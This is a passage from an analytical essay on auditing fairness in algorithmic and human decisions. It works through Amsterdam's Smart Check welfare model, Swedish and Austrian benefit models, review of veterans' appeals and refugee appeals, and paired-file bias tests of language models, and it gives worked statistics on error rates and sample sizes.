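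A defender of the court could reply that the law permits either result in many cases. For none of the seven judges to be wrong, the law would have to permit either result in at least 50 per cent of cases, which is the gap between the grant rates of the strictest and most generous judges. Fischman's method does not determine how many such cases there are, but it gives the minimum error for any assumed number. If all seven judges granted 30 per cent of cases, the minimum error would be zero, even if every decision was wrong.

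The same problem affects comparisons between groups. The biased tribunal in the earlier example granted 90 of 100 valid claims in group A, 50 of 100 in group B and none of the 200 invalid claims. If every judge there would make exactly those decisions, there is no disparity between judges and they agree on every case. Suppose a new judge would also grant 40 of the valid claims that the others refuse in group B, making 90 in each group. This judge would grant 45 per cent of all claims, compared with 35 per cent for the others, and so would be the outlier under a community standard despite being the only judge who treats the groups equally.

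Auerbach and Sobel acknowledge that a community standard cannot detect discrimination that all officials share. They also compare judges only within the same court, because different courts may receive different kinds of cases. Atlanta's judges granted 1.7 per cent of applications, while New York's granted 55.8 per cent. Comparing Atlanta's judges with one another cannot show whether its applicants had much weaker claims or its judges were all too strict.

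## Amsterdam's welfare screening model

A model trained on officials' work can also learn a mistake that every official makes. Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam built and tested such a model, called Smart Check, to select welfare applications for investigation. Outsiders know an unusual amount about its performance because reporters wrote tests that city officials ran on the real data, returning only the totals, since European privacy law barred the city from releasing applicants' records. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports, the newsroom that arranged this, says it believes this was the first time anyone had done so.

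Most of the results appear in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports' account of its methods. When the city re-ran parts of its analysis for the reporters, it could not fully reproduce its earlier numbers, but the findings were much the same.

### What the model predicted

An Amsterdam caseworker reads each welfare application and can send a doubtful one to the investigations department. Investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant or make an unannounced home visit, and the applicant may have to wait longer for money. The investigators can then recommend rejecting the application, lowering the payment or correcting the paperwork. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures reported in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare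 AI* (2025).

The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that investigators would look into fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those cases. It projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The model used 15 features, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and it avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff could see why an application had scored highly. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

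Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". This label records an official's opinion that the application deserved a closer look, not a finding that the applicant committed fraud or was legally ineligible for the benefit. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. For example, one official might think that a forgotten savings account with €40 in it deserved an investigation, while another might just add it to the form.

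More than 50 per cent of the training cases had the positive label, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. An advisory council of benefit recipients and advocates put fraud lower still, at around 3 per cent of applications, when it asked the city to abandon the project in March 2022. The training data contained so many positives because it came from people the city had already chosen to investigate, so the model had little chance to learn what an ordinary application looked like.

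### The false positive share

Amsterdam chose to equalize the false positive share, which is the proportion of all applicants in a group whom the model flags wrongly. Its denominator is the whole group, unlike that of the false positive rate, which counts only people whose applications did not deserve investigation. With Y as the recorded label and p as the share of the group labelled investigation-worthy, the two are related by

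false positive share = P(Ŷ=1, Y=0 | G) = (1 − p) × FPR

The city reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so each group should bear the same share of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that metric measured the efficiency of the model's predictions rather than their effect on vulnerable groups.

Like predictive parity, the metric requires outcomes only for the applications the model flags, so the city could calculate it without knowing how many of the others were in order.

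Wrongly flagging the same percentage of all applicants in each group (an equal false positive share) doesn't give people with sound applications the same protection. Suppose 60 per cent of one group's applications and 47 per cent of another's deserve investigation, and the model wrongly flags 15 in every 100 applicants from each. The first group has 40 sound applications per 100 and the second has 53, so the percentage of sound applications wrongly flagged (the false positive rate) is 37.5 in the first group and about 28 in the second.

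### Rebuilding the confusion matrices

Lighthouse Reports published several rates for the city's original model, comparing applicants with and without Dutch nationality. These rates are enough to recover the whole confusion matrix for each group.

The model flagged 53.04 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, and 33.33 per cent of those flags were wrong (the false discovery rate), giving 17.68 false positives and 35.36 true positives. The false positive rate was 43.88 per cent, so 17.68/0.4388, or 40.3, of the applications did not deserve investigation. The other 59.7 did, and the model flagged 35.36 of them, a true positive rate of 59 per cent. The same calculation for Dutch applicants uses a flag rate of 34.58 per cent, a false discovery rate of 39.60 per cent and a false positive rate of 25.86 per cent.

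| Per 100 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, investigation-worthy | 35.4 | 20.9 |
| Flagged, not investigation-worthy | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Not flagged, investigation-worthy | 24.3 | 26.1 |
| Not flagged, not investigation-worthy | 22.6 | 39.3 |
| Base rate | 60% | 47% |

The metrics disagree about which group the model treated better:

| Metric | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Better for |
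|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 53.0% | 34.6% | Dutch |
| False positive share | 17.7% | 13.7% | Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% | Dutch |
| True positive rate | 59% | 44% | Dutch, whose problems more often went unnoticed |
| False discovery rate | 33.3% | 39.6% | Non-Dutch, whose flags were more often right |

The matrices show that only about 2 of the 18 percentage points between the groups' flag rates arose because more non-Dutch applications deserved investigation. If the Dutch group had also had a base rate of 60 per cent, with its own true and false positive rates, the model would have flagged 37 per cent of it instead of 35. The rest of the gap arose because the model flagged non-Dutch applicants more readily whether or not their applications deserved it. The city could have defended the model by citing the last row, much as Northpointe did for COMPAS, but the argument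 that more non-Dutch applications deserved investigation would have left most of the gap unexplained.

Lighthouse Reports attributes these rates to the original model but does not identify the dataset behind them. The base rates of 60 and 47 per cent resemble those in the training data. But the ratio between the two false positive shares, 1.29, is close to the result of a later test on more recent applications, in which Lighthouse Reports says non-Dutch applicants were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly selected. In either case, the base rates among Amsterdam's ordinary applicants are much lower if caseworkers were roughly right to flag 7 per cent of them.

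### Errors in the label

All these rates treat the officials' view of each application as correct. If officials were quicker to suspect non-Dutch applicants, they might wrongly confirm the model's flag for 5 in every 100 of those applicants. Those 5 people would be counted as true positives when they are false positives.

| | Non-Dutch, as recorded | Non-Dutch, with 5 wrongly confirmed | Dutch, as recorded |
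|---|---|---|---|
| False discovery rate | 33.3% | 42.8% | 39.6% |
| False positive share | 17.7% | 22.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 50.1% | 25.9% |
| True positive rate | 59% | 55% | 44% |
| Base rate | 60% | 55% | 47% |

The only metric that had favoured non-Dutch applicants now favours Dutch applicants. An error smaller than 5 in 100 would also be enough to reverse it, since the false discovery rates become equal at 3.3 in 100, or about one in eleven of the confirmed flags. An error of that size is plausible, because the city itself called the label subjective. As with arrest records, though, the result would not reverse if the same share of flags were wrongly confirmed in both groups.

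The city's preferred metric is just as sensitive to an error in the other direction. If officials had wrongly cleared 4 in every 100 non-Dutch applicants after the model flagged them, the actual false positive share for non-Dutch applicants would be 13.7 per cent, the same as for Dutch applicants. No published evidence suggests that officials were this lenient. But to rule out either error, a second official would have had to review a sample of the files without knowing the first verdict or the applicant's nationality.

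The unflagged applications are harder to assess because the city did not check them in the same way. In its test on recent applications, experts reinvestigated the flagged ones, while an unflagged one counted as a true negative if caseworkers also saw no need to investigate it. If the published matrices instead come from the training data, the unflagged people had been investigated, but only because a caseworker had found them suspicious. In both cases, the count of problems the model missed depends on what caseworkers noticed.

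This affects the true and false positive rates but not the flag rate, false discovery rate or false positive share. Without any information about unflagged applications, the false positive rate could be anywhere from 27 to 100 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and from 17 to 100 per cent for Dutch ones. The real uncertainty is probably much smaller. If the non-Dutch records are correct, the false positive rates would be equal only if caseworkers had missed a problem in more than half of the unflagged Dutch applications they considered sound. The finding that the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often is therefore fairly robust, but the finding that its flags on them were more reliable is not.

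### Reweighting the training data

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before adopting a model. The caseworkers instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

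This result for the caseworkers has the same weakness as the label. If investigators confirmed suspicions about non-Dutch applicants too easily, fewer of the caseworkers' flags on those applicants would have counted as wrong, and the caseworkers would have seemed to treat that group more fairly than they did.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training cases. It gave more weight to investigation-worthy cases with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and did the reverse for cases that were not investigation-worthy. Suppose that 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 47 of 100 Western cases are labelled investigation-worthy, or 53.5 per cent overall. One way to remove the difference is to give non-Western cases a weight of 0.89 if they have this label and 1.16 if they do not, and Western cases weights of 1.14 and 0.88 respectively. Both groups then have a weighted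 base rate of 53.5 per cent, so the model gains less from using proxies for nationality.

This procedure removes the difference between the groups' base rates, whether it came from officials' prejudice or from a real difference in the applications. It reweights the labels but does not correct them, so an official's mistake about a particular person stays in the data.

The reweighting succeeded on the city's chosen metric, as Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gaps in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants and in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew substantially. The city had not tested for parenthood. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that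 the correction could also leave women with a migration background worse off without anyone noticing.

### Whether the gaps had to grow

Lighthouse Reports is wrong to call these side effects unavoidable. It writes that when base rates differ, reducing the gap in false positive rates must widen the gap in false discovery rates, in flag rates or in both. The impossibility theorems rule out closing certain gaps completely at the same time, but they allow all of them to shrink.

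The original model provides a counterexample. If the city had cancelled one in ten of the flags on non-Dutch applicants at random, their flag rate would have fallen from 53.0 to 47.7 per cent, their false positive share from 17.7 to 15.9, their false positive rate from 43.9 to 39.5 and their true positive rate from 59 to 53. All four figures would have moved closer to those for Dutch applicants. The false discovery rate would have stayed at 33.3 per cent, because random cancellation removes right and wrong flags in the same proportion.

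If a better model had also flagged 2 more applications that warranted investigation per 100 Dutch applicants, without adding false positives, the Dutch false discovery rate would have dropped from 39.6 to 37.5 per cent. All five gaps would then have been smaller than before. Cancelling flags by nationality would raise legal problems, so this example is not a recommendation, but it shows that a trade-off was not mathematically unavoidable for the city.

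The city's metric is also compatible with two of the alternatives that the city and the reporters discussed. The false positive share equals the flag rate multiplied by the false discovery rate, so if any two of these are equal across groups, the third is too. A model that flagged 40 of every 100 applicants in each group, 14 of them wrongly, would equalise all three, whatever the base rates. With base rates of 60 and 47 per cent, its false positive rates would be about 35 and 26 per cent, so the remaining disagreement would be about error rates.

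The larger gaps after reweighting are therefore evidence only about this model and this correction. The city could have looked for a version that narrowed the nationality gap without making things worse for parents, though one may not have existed.

### The 2023 pilot

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August. The city had announced it for April to July in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national Algorithm Register.

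The accounts also differ on how staff checked the results. The Pulitzer Center article says that a human would review each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old process, which left the city nothing to compare it with. According to the register, an enforcement officer checked whether each flagged application deserved investigation, while unflagged ones went to the income department, whose staff could still refer them. If the pilot worked this way, problems in unflagged applications came to light only when someone happened to notice them.

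The bias reversed direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also sent more people to investigation than before, although it was meant to send fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

A threshold that was too low would explain the increase in investigations. In data where half the cases are positive, a well-calibrated score of 0.56 means a 56 per cent chance that an application deserves investigation, or odds of 56 to 44. If only 7 per cent of real applications deserve investigation, and they otherwise resemble those in the data, the odds for the same score become 56 × 7 to 44 × 93, a probability of about 9 per cent. To flag only applications with at least a 56 per cent chance of deserving investigation, the city would then have needed a cutoff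 of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low, and that the city could easily have raised it.

A low threshold doesn't explain the reversal as well. It increases wrongful flags in every group, though the gap between groups can change if their scores are distributed differently. The fall in base rates doesn't explain the reversal. In the earlier example, both groups have a false positive share of 15 per cent, with false positive rates of 37 and 28 per cent. If the base rate drops to 7 per cent in both groups and the false positive rates stay the same, the shares become 35 and 26 per cent. This would have hurt non-Dutch applicants, the opposite of what happened.

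The reweighted model may have disadvantaged Dutch applicants in the pilot because applicants in summer 2023 differed from those in the training data in their assets, addresses or benefit histories, in ways that altered the error rates. Or the reweighting may have overcorrected when the model was used on ordinary applicants. Running the original model on the pilot applications would help to distinguish these explanations. If it also disadvantaged the Dutch, the change in applicants was responsible, and if it still disadvantaged the non-Dutch, the reweighting was. Lighthouse Reports instead compares the reweighted model in the pilot with the original model on the earlier applications, so both the model and the applicants differ.

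Officials may also have applied the label differently in the pilot. When they reviewed flags in the first test, they knew their answers would not affect anybody. In the pilot, their answers could lead to an investigation, so they may have become more cautious about confirming a flag, perhaps more so for some applicants than for others.

Chance may also have contributed. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Women would then be 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. With twice as many wrongful flags in each group, a gap at least that large would arise by chance less than one time in twenty.

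The false positive share revealed the reversal, and the choice of metric did not cause it. The weakness was that the city relied almost entirely on this metric when it judged the reweighted model ready. A test of false positive rates that included parents, run on the same data, would have shown their growing disadvantage before the pilot began.

### The decision to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, Amsterdam's alderman for social affairs, told the council in late November 2023 that he was ending the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that "contained enormous bias". The project's manager wanted another 12 months to refine the model, but conceded the city could not say for certain that it did not discriminate. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte.

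Applications went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, described the outcome as "a bit like no decision". His criticism is fair, since the city held the model to a standard it had never applied to its staff. Still, the pilot gave the city no good reason to prefer the model, which was no more accurate and flagged more people for investigation.

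In early October 2023, after the model had processed the pilot applications but before Groot Wassink's announcement, the city's audit office advised the executive to make decisions about the fairness of algorithms itself and to discuss with the council how certain it should be that a system is free of bias. The executive accepted this advice in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), and agreed that bias is at least as hard to detect in human decisions as in an algorithm.

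In 2024, the city planned a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to find out whether staff bias plays a role (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter from Groot Wassink to the council). Random checks would show how often each group's applications have problems when nobody has singled them out, which neither the training data nor the Smart Check pilot could show.

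### Benefit systems elsewhere in Europe

Independent evaluations of public systems in use are still rare, as *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes in its audit of a public employment agency. Governments have sometimes released their own results. In February 2024, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions assessed a fraud model and found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic it analysed, both in whom the model referred for checks and in the outcomes.

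Some agencies can observe the outcome they want to predict. Austria's employment service designed a model called AMAS to estimate whether job seekers would soon find work. Its short-term measure was at least 90 days of employment within seven months. The service planned to concentrate its support on people with middling prospects. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, tested the published model on young job seekers in Vienna and found that it misclassified more than 30 per cent of them. It placed women in the group with good prospects too often, which would have deprived them of support. Most of the corrections tested made the model fairer with little or no loss of performance. The outcome is still a proxy for needing support, because a person who found a job may have needed help to get it.

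Sweden comes closest to supplying what Amsterdam lacked. Its Social Insurance Agency used a model to select parents for investigation when they claimed compensation for staying home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* analysed 6,129 investigations from 2017, of which the model had selected 5,082 and the agency had selected 1,047 at random. The random cases show how often each group made mistakes, including among people the model would not have selected.

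| Comparison | Ratio of selection rates | Ratio of false positive rates | Whose flags were more often right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women to men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | Men's |
| Foreign to Swedish background | nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | Foreign background |
| No degree to degree | over 3.3 | over 3 | No degree |
| Below to above median income | 3.0 | over 3 | Below median income |

The metrics conflict for people with a foreign background but agree for women. The model selected women more often than men, flagged a larger share of the women who had made no mistake, and was less often right when it flagged women. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, so the agency could not attribute the gap to a difference in behaviour. The sample is fairly small for this comparison. If half of it were women and a fifth of applications contained a mistake, the estimated difference between the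 sexes would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way, but a difference of that size would still be too small to explain the gap in selection.

The model would have passed the agency's own fairness test. In the first stage, a group failed if its share of the flagged cases was more than double or less than half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differed by more than 30 percentage points. If women were half of the random sample, they could make up 80 per cent of the flagged cases and still pass. Only people with higher education failed this stage, and every group passed the second.

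Random selection solved the problem of missing cases, but the problem with the label remained. Investigators recorded whether an application contained a mistake, but not whether the parent had intended it. When the agency estimated fraud, it treated mistakes as intentional if two or more days had been wrongly paid, and so classified nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes as fraudulent. With a cutoff of four days, the figure would have been just over 6 per cent.

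Sweden's data protection authority began an inspection in June 2025, and the agency stopped using the model during the inspection. The authority closed the case that November, as Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* reports. In 2026, the Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* examined seven agencies, including the one that had used the model, and concluded that the state's efforts to prevent ethnic discrimination in decisions about individuals were not effective.

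The Social Insurance Agency told Computer Weekly that it had no plans to bring the model back, because employers now send it records of when parents were absent from work. Those records are direct evidence about whether a parent stayed home on the days claimed, so the agency has less need to guess from the parent's profile.

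## Building a standard of correctness from the law of the domain

Someone who knows the law has to work out whether an applicant's fear of persecution is well founded, or whether a veteran is legally entitled to a disability payment, because no record can settle these questions the way an employer's records can show whether a parent stayed home from work. Even then, it may only be possible to determine which results the law allowed.

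Barale and colleagues argue that fairness assessments need stronger grounding in the legal domain. In practice, this means writing down four things before calculating any metric.

| | Refugee claim | Federal bail decision in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Legal test | Does the applicant have a well-founded fear of persecution for a Convention reason? | Would release create too great a risk of flight or danger? |
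| Relevant facts | The applicant's account, supporting evidence, conditions in the country | The charge, the evidence, the defendant's history |
| Lawful discretion | Whether to believe the applicant, how to weigh conflicting reports | How much weight each factor gets, which conditions to impose |
| Who suffers from errors | A wrongly refused applicant may face persecution | A wrongly detained defendant loses liberty, and a wrongly released one may harm others |

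The legal test determines which recorded outcomes matter. In decisions about pretrial release, rearrest is relevant in federal court, where judges may consider danger to the community, but not under the New York rule that allowed judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date.

Legislation sometimes lists the facts relevant to a decision. As Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, the federal Bail Reform Act requires judges to consider a defendant's employment and criminal history, among other things, and several states list the risk factors that their tools may use. These lists are a starting point for choosing the legitimate characteristics in conditional parity. They do not settle the choice, because a lawful factor such as criminal history can reflect earlier discrimination, and the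 rules conflict over some demographic factors.

Deciding which error matters more is harder. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does grave harm, and that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detaining them. If that is right, a bail court should worry most about its false positive rate. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, would also count burdens that error rates leave out, such as the delay and paperwork applicants face in a screening system.

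Once the law is clear, an agency can look for evidence of correctness in several places:

| Source of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blind re-adjudication of a random sample | How often each group gets the wrong decision on its files | Reviewers make mistakes too, and see only what is in the file |
| Internal quality review | Mistakes that the agency recognizes | The agency decides what counts as a mistake |
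| Reversal on appeal | Mistakes that a higher body corrected | It covers only people who appealed |
| Random audits | Facts that are missing from the file | They burden honest people and cannot settle legal questions |
| Annotation of reasons | Wrong legal tests, ignored evidence | The written reasons may not be the real ones |
| Paired files | Whether group membership alone changes the result | Neither result need be correct |

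### Blind re-adjudication

The most direct method is to have qualified reviewers decide a random sample of cases again. The sample should include grants as well as refusals. The agency should remove the original result, the reasons, the official's name and, where possible, signs of group membership from the files. Removing signs of group membership is often impossible in refugee cases, because the claim may be based on the applicant's nationality or religion.

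Reviewers can only judge the decision on the file they receive. If an official never asked applicants from one group about a key event, or used a poor interpreter, those applicants' files will look weak and the refusals will look correct. Reviewers may also make the same mistakes as the original officials, a problem that also affects comparisons of judges with one another. Using lawyers from outside the agency as reviewers reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

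A random audit can fill some gaps in the file because it collects new facts, as Sweden's random investigations and Amsterdam's re-investigations did. It works well for questions such as whether a claimant has undeclared savings, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a frightened applicant's account is credible.

### How many files a comparison needs

Suppose officials decide 10 per cent of group A's cases wrongly and 15 per cent of group B's. An agency wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this gap with a significance test at the 5 per cent level. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of files it needs from each group is approximately

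n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The result is 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025 = 682. A more exact version of the formula gives 686, so the agency needs about 690 files per group.

This assumes that the reviewers are always right. Suppose instead that they misjudge one file in ten, whether the original decision was right or wrong. Of every 100 decisions in group A, 10 are wrong and 90 are right. The reviewers identify 9 of the wrong decisions but also mark 9 of the right ones as wrong, so they report an error rate of 18 per cent. In group B they report 22 per cent. The measured gap shrinks from 5 points to 4, and the number of files needed rises to about 1,570 per group.

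Having more than one reviewer read each file can reduce the number of files needed. Suppose two reviewers read each file independently and a third decides when they disagree. If each reviewer misjudges 10 per cent of files, the majority misjudges 2.8 per cent, and about 880 files per group are enough. But the first two reviewers disagree on 18 per cent of files, so the agency pays for about 1,900 readings per group, compared with 1,570 with one reviewer per file. The extra reviewers are worthwhile mainly when a group has fewer than 1,570 files.

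A larger sample does not help if reviewers are less accurate for one group. If officials make mistakes in 10 per cent of cases in both groups, but reviewers misjudge 10 per cent of group A's files and 5 per cent of group B's, the reported error rates will be 18 per cent for group A and 14 per cent for group B, even though the true rates are equal.

The calculation also combines wrongful refusals with wrongful grants. Equal opportunity concerns only valid claims, so detecting a difference between wrongful refusal rates of 10 and 15 per cent requires about 690 valid claims from each group, even with perfect reviewers. If 30 per cent of claims are valid, reviewers would have to read about 2,300 files per group.

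### Quality review of veterans' appeals

Some agencies already review random samples of their decisions. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals hears veterans' appeals against government decisions on their benefits. For nearly 15 years, it sent a random 5 to 10 per cent of its judges' draft decisions to a team of staff attorneys. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before issuing the decision.

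*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used the random selection to test whether the reviews worked, with data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. Veterans appealed reviewed decisions about as often as unreviewed ones, and the court above the Board overturned or returned both at about the same rate.

The Board nevertheless reported that 91 to 95 per cent of its decisions were accurate. According to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019), when the review team found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed, the court sent it back nearly three-quarters of the time. David Ames, a co-author who had run the review office, called the accuracy rate "an essentially arbitrary number".

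The two figures are more compatible than they seem. Suppose veterans appeal 8 of every 100 decisions and the court sends back 6. If none of the other 92 contained an error, the Board would still be 94 per cent accurate. However, the Board's reviewers had passed most of the decisions that the court sent back, so they were evidently not looking for the faults that concerned the court. Ho and colleagues conclude that the programme probably failed by design, because finding more errors would have lowered the accuracy rate. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues add that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress.

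The court may send back a case that the veteran should not have won. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) found that the court sent back all or part of more than 80 per cent of appealed cases in fiscal years 2019 to 2022. About three-quarters of the reasons for doing so concerned the Board's explanation of its decision. The court's figures are therefore a poor estimate of how often veterans received the wrong result, although a decision that is not properly explained is hard for a veteran to challenge.

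GAO reported that in fiscal year 2022, the Board's reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled drafts under the newer appeals system, an accuracy rate of 91.9 per cent. The reviewers counted a mistake only if a majority of the team considered it "undebatable". Judges could ignore the reviewers' corrections, and the Board did not check whether they had.

The definition of an error can raise or lower the measured accuracy rate. In 2002, GAO complained that the Board was understating its accuracy by counting formatting errors that would never have led the court to return a decision. If the Board had excluded these errors, its accuracy rate for 2001 would have been 92 per cent.

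A sample of 1,779 files is large enough to estimate the overall error rate to within about 1.3 percentage points. It could also support a comparison between two groups of equal size, if the reviewers were reliable. But a group that made up a tenth of the sample would have only 178 files, and its error rate could be estimated only to within about 4 points.

### Reversal on appeal

Appeals provide a second judgment from outside the office that made the original decision. Rehaag's *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026) uses appeals to study a Canadian law of March 2026. The law removes the right to a full refugee hearing from people who make a claim more than a year after first entering Canada. An immigration officer instead assesses the risk they face, typically on paper, and they cannot appeal on the merits.

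Rehaag examined nearly 29,000 published decisions from 2006 to 2025. About one claim in nine was late, and late claims disproportionately involved persecution based on gender or sexual orientation. Appeal bodies and courts overturned tribunals' refusals of late claims on these grounds more often than refusals of other late claims. Late claims on other grounds did somewhat worse on review than timely ones.

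Reversal rates can differ between groups even when error rates do not. Suppose a tribunal refuses 200 claims in each of two groups, and 40 refusals in each group are wrong. An appeal body that makes no mistakes hears 40 appeals from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals that claimants appeal | 30 | 10 |
| Right refusals that claimants appeal | 10 | 30 |
| Reversal rate | 75% | 25% |
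| True error rate among refusals | 20% | 20% |
| Error rates that the appeals alone allow | 15–95% | 5–85% |

Group A may have had better advice about which refusals to challenge. The bounds in the last row are wide because nobody has checked the 160 unappealed refusals in each group. Appeals also provide little evidence about wrongful grants, since a successful claimant has no reason to appeal.

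This weakness has a limited effect on Rehaag's argument because he wants to know which claimants the appeal system was correcting mistakes for, and reversals are direct evidence of that. They would be much weaker evidence that tribunals made more mistakes in claims about gender and sexual orientation than in other claims.

### Annotating the reasons

A lawyer can find some mistakes in the written reasons without deciding the whole case again, such as applying the wrong legal test or failing to mention a medical report that supports the claim. Annotators can also record the ground for each refusal, such as credibility or the availability of protection in the applicant's home country, and compare groups. If credibility explains a quarter of refusals in one group and three-quarters in another, reviewers can check the credibility refusals for errors.

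Language models make this practical for thousands of decisions. Rehaag used AI tools to extract the timing and grounds of each claim, and repeated runs agreed on timing 94 per cent of the time. A human check found that 32 of 33 labels marking a claim as late were a "reasonable reading" of the decision. With so few labels checked, the true share could be as low as 84 per cent. A reasonable reading is also a lower standard than a correct one, which matters more for judgments about the quality of reasoning than for dates.

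A more basic limitation is that written reasons can be a poor guide to whether a decision was correct. An official who disbelieves an applicant because of prejudice can still write a careful paragraph about inconsistent dates. An inadequate explanation may also accompany the right result, as in the veterans' cases. Annotation is therefore more useful for finding possible mistakes than for estimating how many there are.

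### Paired files

A paired test changes one fact about a person and keeps the rest of the file the same. It fits a principle, which the US Supreme Court stated in 1920, that the law should treat people in similar situations alike. It is also easier to run on a language model than on officials, who would notice if they received the same file twice.

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) built such a test from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. It varied 65 characteristics, including the defendant's sex and wealth, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial. The characteristics had 161 possible values in total, which produced 177,100 versions of the cases. Sixteen language models then sentenced the defendants.

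The researchers used legal knowledge to decide which comparisons were fair. A defendant's occupation should not usually affect the sentence, but it can be legally relevant to accepting bribes, so they excluded such cases when testing occupation. They then compared the sentences for different versions of the same case:

ln(sentence + 1) = case effect + α × changed characteristic + error

The case effect absorbs everything that the versions have in common, so α measures the effect of the change. Across 15 models at the setting that minimizes randomness, changing a characteristic altered the sentence in more than 15 per cent of cases on average. In 14 of the 15 models, more characteristics had statistically significant effects than chance would explain. When the defendant's sex had an effect, women generally received shorter sentences. Rural household registration tended to lengthen sentences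 when it had an effect.

The evidence of bias is stronger than the evidence of inconsistency. A language model can give different answers to identical prompts, even at that setting, so some of the 15 per cent may be ordinary variation. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) shows why such a rate needs a baseline. In tests on American census data, hiding some people's race and sex changed which fairness method an audit recommended in 37.3 per cent of comparisons. But rerunning the audit with complete data changed the recommendation in 53.8 per cent, partly because each rerun drew different data. A paired test should likewise include repeated runs of the unchanged file. Random variation is less of a problem for α, because it doesn't consistently favour one group.

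Even a model with no bias could sentence badly. The model-generated sentences in the study differed from the real ones by about 65 months on average. Hu and colleagues also compared the size of this error between groups, a comparison that treats the judge's sentence as correct. In their hypothetical example, a model gives men 100 months and women 200 when the real sentence is 150 for both. The error is 50 months for each group, so this metric shows no problem, although the paired test does.

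Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not use step-by-step reasoning, so the study is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Its results apply only to Chinese criminal law, but they show that the method can work on real legal files.

How to interpret a paired test depends on the law. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias in leading models, asks a model to summarize an asylum claim and changes only the applicant's name. The file names a neutral country, which is sensible because changing the applicant's nationality would alter the merits of the claim. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), GPT-4 was 15.6 percentage points more likely to admit someone escaping persecution than someone joining family, and it also preferred people with more education. Refugee law requires a tribunal to consider persecution and makes education irrelevant, while the rules of a skilled-worker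 programme would do roughly the reverse. The paper treats the similarity between the model's preferences and those of human respondents as support for using such models in immigration, but people's preferences are not the legal test either.

### When the law allows two answers

Reviewers may disagree about a file because one of them made a mistake, such as missing a document, or because the law leaves the decision to the official's judgment. An agency can separate these cases by asking each reviewer how they would decide and whether a competent official could lawfully decide the opposite. The reviewers then exchange reasons and correct any answer that rested on an oversight. If both still think that either result is lawful, they mark the file as open.

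Some courts already make a similar distinction. The court that hears veterans' appeals, for example, generally must use a panel of judges instead of a single judge when the outcome is reasonably debatable.

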